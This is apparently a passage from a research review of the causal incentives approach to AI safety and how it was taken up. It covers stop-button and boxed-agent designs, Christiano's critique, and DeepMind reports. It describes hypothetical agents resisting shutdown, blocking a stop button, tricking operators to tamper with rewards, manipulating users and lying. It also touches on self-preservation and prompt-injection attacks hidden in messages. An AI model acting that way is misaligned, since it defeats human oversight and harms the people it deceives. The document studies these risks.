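Updating mattered most for the phone tasks, where the danger often appears only after the agent has started. In one task, a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. With the method, the GPT-4o agent also resisted seven out of ten attacks hidden in messages or posts, compared with one out of ten with the existing safety prompt.

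Each action cost about three times as much as before. In some tests, the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, partly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Two of the weaker models sometimes added false nodes to their diagrams after reading a hidden attack.

These results don't show that the causal structure is what helps. The comparison prompts also asked the model to think about safety, but didn't have it write and revise a long description of the task. A fairer test would give the model the same amount of work with an ordinary list of risks. Hahm and colleagues use the program's vocabulary and software, but they don't analyze the diagrams for incentives. They label some utility nodes as safety outcomes, such as a privacy violation, so the diagram works as a structured reminder of what could go wrong.

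*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) also borrows the program's vocabulary for use in economics. It extends the program's structural models with limits on what an agent can choose and inputs that the modeller leaves open. This lets a modeller build a large model from smaller ones and solve it in stages, for example to work out how much a person should save in each period. The paper cites the work on reward tampering and recommenders as background but doesn't assess any safety proposal. It also has a close connection to the program, since Sebastian Benthall was on the working group's 2023 list of members.

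### A stop button missing from the plan

Holtman made more use of the diagrams, to specify how an agent should work. In their 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues listed this among the outside uses that encouraged them, and described it as a framework for making agents indifferent to human intervention. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) uses two diagrams for each agent instead of one. One shows the learning world, the environment in which the agent acts and collects data, and the other shows the planning world, the model in which it works out what to do. The designer can deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one.

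To build an agent with a stop button, Holtman includes the button's effect in the learning world but leaves it out of the planning world. Pressing the button stops the agent in reality, but the agent plans as if it could carry on afterward, so it has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. The same method can stop the agent automatically after a fixed time, or if its expected utility rises above a set limit, which might be a sign that it has suddenly become much more powerful.

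Holtman also explains how the design could fail. An agent built to make paperclips might consider threatening people into helping. It may correctly predict that they are more likely to give in if they cannot reach the stop button. The agent then has a reason to block the button, even though it plans as if pressing the button would not affect it. Removing one causal link leaves this indirect incentive in place, much as the redesigned mobile game in Armstrong and Gorman's objection still allowed the same manipulation by another route.

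This is a stronger influence than a shared vocabulary, because the safety mechanism is a difference between two diagrams. Holtman had to change the program's notation to express it, since a single diagram would not show where the agent's plan differs from reality.

### The agent in the box

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) is the clearest example from outside the program of a diagram affecting a design, and one of the earliest. It describes a theoretical agent that would not seek power over the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximises reward only for the current episode. By the time it could affect anything outside the room, it has received all the reward it is designed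 to maximise.

Cohen and colleagues diagrammed this set-up using the conventions of the 2019 paper on agent incentives. No path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode, so according to the diagram, the agent has no incentive to control the outside world. But they warned that such "nice" properties of a diagram do not guarantee that the agent will behave "nicely", and repeated the warning in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

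The agent acts on its learned model of the world, which may differ from the researchers' diagram. It might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all its experience. But an agent with the first belief might trick the operator into doing something outside that later changes the stored number. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator are indistinguishable in training for a similar reason.

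The researchers therefore added a safeguard that gives each of the agent's possible world models a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs while an episode is running. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more units of memory starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which the outside world affects rewards during the episode has to track that world as well as the room, which should take more memory.

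Cohen and colleagues assume that this is true of every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind. They prove that the probability that the agent keeps returning to dangerous models approaches 0 as β does. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the algorithm would require far too much computation to be practical.

Here the researchers changed the design because they found a gap in the argument based on the diagram. They might have found it without the diagram, since they also explain the basic idea in four sentences that don't use one. They were also not complete outsiders, since Hutter had supervised Everitt's doctorate.

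### Verdicts that changed within the program

The program's own researchers produced two clearer changes of verdict. In the first, Langlois and Everitt's finding about which learning algorithms ignore interruptions contradicted the explanation Jan Leike and colleagues had suggested. A developer who had relied on that explanation might now choose a different algorithm. Part of this verdict was already known, since Everitt and colleagues say the work generalises earlier results by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on Q-learning and SARSA.

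The other was Kenton and colleagues' warning that the redesigned recommender can regain its incentive to change users' opinions, depending on how engineers train the click predictor.

Both cases concern a specific learning rule or source of data, details that the 2019 comparison deliberately left out. Neither gives a developer a reason to choose one of debate, reward modeling and CIRL over the others.

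## Objections and the limits of uptake

In 2021, a leading alignment researcher argued that incentive analysis was unlikely to become central to making AI systems safe. The program had not yet produced path-specific objectives or its test for agents. Members of the working group accepted most of the facts behind the argument, and three years later one of them described several of the same problems in a doctoral thesis.

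### Christiano's argument

The critic was Paul Christiano, who had helped devise IDA. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum at the end of April 2021, a reader asked him how valuable he found several theoretical research programs. He gave his opinions but warned that they were half-baked and that he did not know all of the work well.

He thought people should apply this kind of analysis to the reinforcement learning systems they deploy. He also thought it useful to get researchers in that field to think formally about incentives, and expected the framework to make this easier. But he doubted that the framework could replace other kinds of safety work or add much to them.

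Christiano expected that even if the framework captured every incentive, most of the systems people want to deploy would have problematic control incentives. Developers could not then reject a design for having such an incentive, because they would have to reject nearly everything.

Suppose an AI assistant has the job of getting refunds for its user. It succeeds by changing what a shop's staff believe, so its causal diagram has a path from its messages through those beliefs to its reward. The assistant uses this path whether it quotes the shop's refund policy or lies about a broken product. Cutting the path would prevent the lie, but it would also remove the assistant's reason to make an honest case.

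Christiano concluded that developers would need to know how a particular agent responds to its incentives. Even if they set aside the possibility that the agent has learned some other goal, they would need to know exactly what the incentives are. For the refund assistant, they would have to find out which messages make a refund more likely and whether any of those messages are lies. Christiano found it less clear why they would then need a general framework.

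Developers with limited time must choose which variables to study closely, and a causal graph can rule some of them out. Incentive analysis could therefore save work at the start, even if other methods were needed to study the remaining variables.

Christiano also thought that the existing approach, even with easy improvements, would miss many important incentives, so nobody should treat it as an assurance of safety. In his example, agent A predicts the world and agent B optimises A's predictions about B's actions. Suppose A forecasts a firm's profit from each advert B could run, and B runs the one with the highest forecast. A forecasts 10 for an honest advert and 15 for a misleading one, because it expects customers to believe the misleading one.

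B therefore runs the misleading advert. But B's utility is A's forecast, which A makes before any customer sees the advert. No path runs from B's choice through the customers' beliefs to the forecast, so a diagram with B as the only agent shows no incentive to mislead customers. Yet A and B together act like a single agent that deceives customers for profit.

A better treatment of several agents would handle this example, but it would not make incentive analysis work as a filter. Christiano made that objection while assuming the framework was complete.

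Overall, he was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and what it means for them to be aligned. He did not expect to apply its algorithms directly either, but thought researchers might learn something useful by solving its well-defined problems.

### The group's replies

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt answered in the comments. Carey basically agreed with Christiano about the facts but was more hopeful about what they meant for the program.

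Carey strongly agreed that nobody could remove control incentives on every variable. The more modest goal was to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive or why this was impossible under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility would also be useful, because it could justify spending more on learning-based approaches.

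A developer who accepts this reply would not fail the refund assistant just because its diagram shows a control incentive. The developer would allow it to influence the staff's beliefs about the purchase but might forbid it to gain by changing what its own user wants.

The program later pursued this goal in its work on path-specific objectives and shutdown. Christiano's objection to a general filter still stands, but these results show that analyzing one variable can be informative.

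Carey also agreed that safety sometimes depends on more than whether a decision affects a variable. The group had privately discussed more specific claims, such as that a particular decision causes a variable to take a particular value. For the refund assistant, such a claim would be that a message makes the staff believe something false. The weaker claim, that messages affect beliefs, is true of every assistant that can do the job.

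As for the incentives that the formalism missed, Carey said the group was starting to study side effects. This work led to the impact incentives in the 2024 thesis. Everitt replied that multi-agent diagrams were meant for cases like the example with two agents. The group was still working through the subtleties, but he was fairly confident that it would find a good account.

The group has since provided part of that account with causal games and the test for agents, but it has not extended the graphical tests for incentives to settings with several agents.

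Carey conceded that the group had not engaged much with safety issues in the previous year, partly because projects had to fit into people's doctorates, which would remain true in the coming year. With some of the framework finished, Carey expected the group to do more safety work and to learn how useful causal models were for it. Carey suggested testing this by applying causal analysis and its alternatives to a range of safety problems.

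### Carey's assessment in 2024

In a June 2024 thesis, with more results to judge, Carey wrote that the program had succeeded in making safety problems more precise and organised, citing path-specific objectives, which unified several earlier proposals. Carey also wrote that the program had given other theorists a starting point, for instance in work on deception, but that applying these ideas to safe AI design had been only a partial success.

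The list of practical follow-ups is short. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues devised a behavioural version of instrumental control incentives and applied it to large language models. Other researchers proposed using incentive concepts to measure manipulation or audit AI systems. Members of the working group took part in both the recommender and the language model work, so the list contains little evidence that outsiders were putting the concepts into practice.

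The thesis defines intent in a way that suggests a behavioural test. An agent intends the outcomes that would have to be guaranteed for it to do just as well with a different choice. In the earlier recommender example, polarising posts had a click rate of 0.65 and neutral posts had 0.50. If users were going to acquire the polarised opinions anyway, neutral posts would also reach 0.65. The change in opinions is the only reason to choose polarising posts, so by this definition the recommender intends it. An experimenter could similarly guarantee an outcome and see whether a language model still tries to bring it about.

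Carey suggests that few people had used the concepts in experiments partly because doing so takes a lot of causal knowledge. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, for example, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how the users' preferences would change naturally. Most leading AI systems did not use causal models, and user data can be expensive.

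The theorem that robust agents must learn causal models offered some hope, since a designer might be able to use the agent's own model. Carey doubted this would be easy. Real systems do not cope with every possible change to their environment, so they may not have learned the whole model. What they have learned may be spread over millions of weights. Even if a designer extracted and used the model, the safer system might perform worse than the original.

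Later work has partly eased this limitation. The paper on general agents discussed above, earlier titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), showed that the model a researcher can recover from an agent's choices must become more accurate as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. MONA avoids much of the problem because developers don't have to model everything an action might lead to.

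The graphical tests also show only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. Suppose users with polarised opinions clicked on 51 percent of posts instead of 80 percent. The diagram would be the same and the recommender would still have an incentive to polarise users, but it would gain much less from doing so.

| Click rate of polarised users | Neutral posts | Polarising posts | Gain from polarising |
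|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.150 |
| 51 percent | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

A penalty of 0.01 for showing polarising posts would change the best policy in the lower row but not in the upper one. A designer can't tell from the diagram which case applies. Christiano had raised much the same problem when he said developers would need to know the details of an incentive.

Carey advised researchers to start from safety problems and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses. Suppose researchers want AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could help identify which observations would change an optimal decision, but the researchers would also need to know how much each observation matters and whether the system can explain itself.

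The 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge works roughly this way, although it doesn't measure the strength of an incentive either.

The last limitation concerns counterfactuals. Suppose a website shows polarising posts to 1,000 randomly chosen users and neutral posts to another 1,000, and 500 people in each group click. Perhaps the kind of post made no difference to anyone. Or perhaps half of all users click only on polarising posts and the other half click only on neutral ones, so the kind of post made a difference to everyone. The experiment cannot distinguish the two cases, because no user can be in both groups at once.

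Carey's definitions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives all compare what happens in two versions of the same case. This causes little difficulty when a graph alone rules an incentive out, but it makes the incentive's strength hard to estimate from data.

An agent's own world model may not help, because neither theorem about world models shows that agents can answer counterfactual questions. Carey proposed adding assumptions about which variables are independent, or finding definitions that are easier to test. The behavioural version that Ward and colleagues used is a step towards such definitions.

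### Comparing proposals without the diagrams

The 2019 diagrams could have become a standard way to compare safety proposals, but the next large comparison did not use them. In 2020, Evan Hubinger, who had led the work on learned goals, published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He judges each proposal in prose on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is competitive in training if developers can train the system without spending much more than they would on a less safe one. It is competitive in performance if the finished system is capable enough that people have no strong reason to use something else.

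Hubinger's list includes versions of amplification, debate and reward modeling, all of which Everitt, Kumar and colleagues had diagrammed. But the two comparisons divide the proposals differently. Hubinger counts amplification as one proposal when it is combined with regular inspections of the model, and as another when it is combined with a search for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably. Both additions are meant to stop the model from learning the wrong goal. The 2019 diagram for IDA would be the same for both proposals, because it has no separate node for a learned goal.

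A CID of a training set-up mainly helps assess outer alignment, one of Hubinger's four criteria. For instance, it can show that a system could earn reward by changing the feedback it receives. It doesn't show which goal the system will learn, how much the training will cost or how capable the result will be. Someone choosing a proposal to develop would need to know all three.

Judging proposals in prose can also leave their details unclear. A writer can call a training signal "approval" without saying whether the overseer waits to see an action's outcome before approving it. Anyone who draws a causal diagram has to specify this, as the MONA researchers did. The diagrams could therefore have made parts of Hubinger's comparison more precise, though they could not have replaced it.

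A later survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), covers many more approaches and compares them in another way. For each research agenda, it lists which of a standard set of alignment problems the agenda might help with, how pessimistic a scenario it is meant for, and whether its approach is, for example, behavioural, mathematical or engineering-based. This format makes an agenda quick to look up, but it doesn't describe the causal structure of any proposal.

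### Causal work at DeepMind and in yearly reviews

The program began at Google DeepMind, which also builds the Gemini models, so the company is a good place to look for uptake. In its August 2024 report, the company's AGI safety team did not include causal incentives among its three "big bets" for the previous year and a half, which were amplified oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), frontier safety (testing models for dangerous capabilities) and interpretability.

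*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) gave the causal incentives work its own section. It described the work as a long-running stream of research and highlighted the test for agents and the theorem about robust agents. It said the work continued to inform safety methods that manage an agent's incentives, such as process supervision, which rewards the steps of a task instead of only its outcome. It also suggested using the work to check whether an agent's behaviour is consistent over long periods.

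The reference to process supervision, made the year before MONA appeared, is the best evidence in these documents that causal work influenced other safety research at the company. But the team was describing its own work, and the report doesn't give an example of a design decision that changed because of an incentive analysis.

The abstract of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's technical safety plan from April 2025, describes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to build an aligned model, using amplified oversight and robust training. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, through monitoring and access control. Interpretability, uncertainty estimates and safer design patterns are supposed to strengthen both.

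The abstract does not mention incentive analysis as a separate line of work. This is only weak evidence of low uptake, because an abstract names broad approaches, and a designer could use a causal diagram within several of them. The omission does suggest that the company did not regard the diagrams as the unifying framework for its plan.

The team's next major report, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), covers causal work in a single paragraph, the last of seven research sections. The paragraph is about agency, particularly what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. In it, Shah and Farquhar mention the theorem about general agents and the tests of goal-directedness in language models, and look forward to a theory of "behavioural interpretability". The paragraph doesn't mention causal influence diagrams or the comparison of safety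 proposals.

Shah and Farquhar discuss MONA under amplified oversight and explain its benefit in the program's vocabulary of incentives, but without a diagram. Counting sections or diagrams would therefore miss some of the program's influence.

The yearly reviews of technical AI safety show a similar change of subject. In 2024, the reviewers listed causal incentives under "Understanding agency", in the part on theory. They wrote that the program had originally aimed to design environments in which agents have no incentive to defect, and that it now used causal models to understand agents. They estimated that it had the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers.

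| Research area in the 2024 review | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' outputs through training | 1,000 or more |
| Evaluating capabilities and safety | 100 or more |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100 or more |
| Causal incentives | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

The program was tiny compared with the main empirical areas, but not unusually small for theory. The estimates are rough because the reviewers were not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about an hour on each entry. They reported finding no critiques of the program, although Christiano's comments and Armstrong and Gorman's post had been public for three years.

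*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) covers about 800 links and has no heading for causal incentives. Relevant papers may be under other headings, such as agent foundations or theories of how several AIs behave together. The heading "Causal Abstractions" covers different work, on checking whether a neural network's internal workings match a simpler causal model. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry this time, but errors remained. A commenter involved in one of the listed agendas pointed out that three papers credited to it had made-up titles.

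Citations are hard to interpret as a measure of uptake, because a researcher may cite the program only to say how their own work differs. For example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026), a paper on personal AI assistants, cites the work of Everitt and colleagues as "descriptive" analysis, which identifies the incentives an agent already has. Su instead aims to create incentives, by giving an assistant more computing power or wider permissions when its past work has proved reliable.

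One of Su's experiments bears on Christiano's point about how particular agents respond. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models completed their tasks, while giving them more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent. Someone who drew a diagram with the promised reward as the model's utility would probably have expected the described incentives to affect task completion. The diagram would have been a poor guide to these models because it assumes that the agent wants whatever is in the utility node.

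### Other explanations for the limited uptake

Causal work has only a small place in these documents, but this does not prove that the method failed. Since 2019, the systems that safety researchers study have changed, and so has the work that companies want from those researchers.

Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligent systems. It avoided working on the safety priorities of current Gemini models, because these took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. By 2026, the team thought that current models resembled the systems that will speed up AI research closely enough that progress on one would carry over to the other. It also wanted to be ready in case Gemini models soon began to drive that research.

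Shah told Wiblin in an interview that the team's main difficulty had become getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation, rather than finding the ideal approach. Adding a safety feature to Gemini means dealing with hundreds of constraints, and changing one thing can have unpredictable effects on others. The team therefore needed more software engineering relative to research, and a better way to compare proposals on paper would do little to meet that need.

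In 2019, a researcher who wanted to know what a future agent might be trying to do had little evidence beyond its training set-up. Language models also gave researchers a new source of evidence about why a system acts as it does, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Shah and Farquhar accept that this text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer, but they argue that it is informative on difficult tasks, where the model cannot succeed without it.

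Shah and Farquhar describe a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself. An incentive analysis could have shown that staying switched on would help such a model earn reward, and a researcher might have stopped there. When the team investigated, it found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. Christiano thought developers would need this sort of detail, and the team found it by studying one model closely.

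The turn to practical work doesn't explain everything, because DeepMind kept some theoretical research going. Shah and Farquhar report new theory about debate, which addresses a trick called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Under the new rules, the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of picking one to challenge. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but can't because of the confusion they created.

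The 2019 diagram of debate would be the same under the old rules and the new ones. The important questions are how a judge should combine the statements and how much work each debater has to do. In this case, the theory that survived dealt with the details of a particular proposal, which supports the view that the diagrams were too general for the questions developers were asking.

DeepMind's experiments on debate support the same conclusion. In 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that when debaters had information the judge lacked, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge the information. When both had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team suspected the models were bad at judging, a problem that a diagram would not have shown.

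DeepMind also dropped or reduced some empirical work. By 2024, it had decided not to invest more in studying how networks learn, because this research had mostly not improved safety as hoped. It later moved most of its interpretability researchers off sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features, after mainly negative results on practical tasks. Causal research was therefore not the only work that had to compete with projects that had clearer uses.

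The program's size and choices also mattered. The group had too few researchers, many of them finishing doctorates, to build tools for every proposal it had diagrammed. The small staff may also be a result of limited uptake, and we cannot tell from the 2024 estimate which caused the other. But some of the change was deliberate, since by 2023 the group had chosen to work towards a theory of agency instead of comparing more safety proposals.
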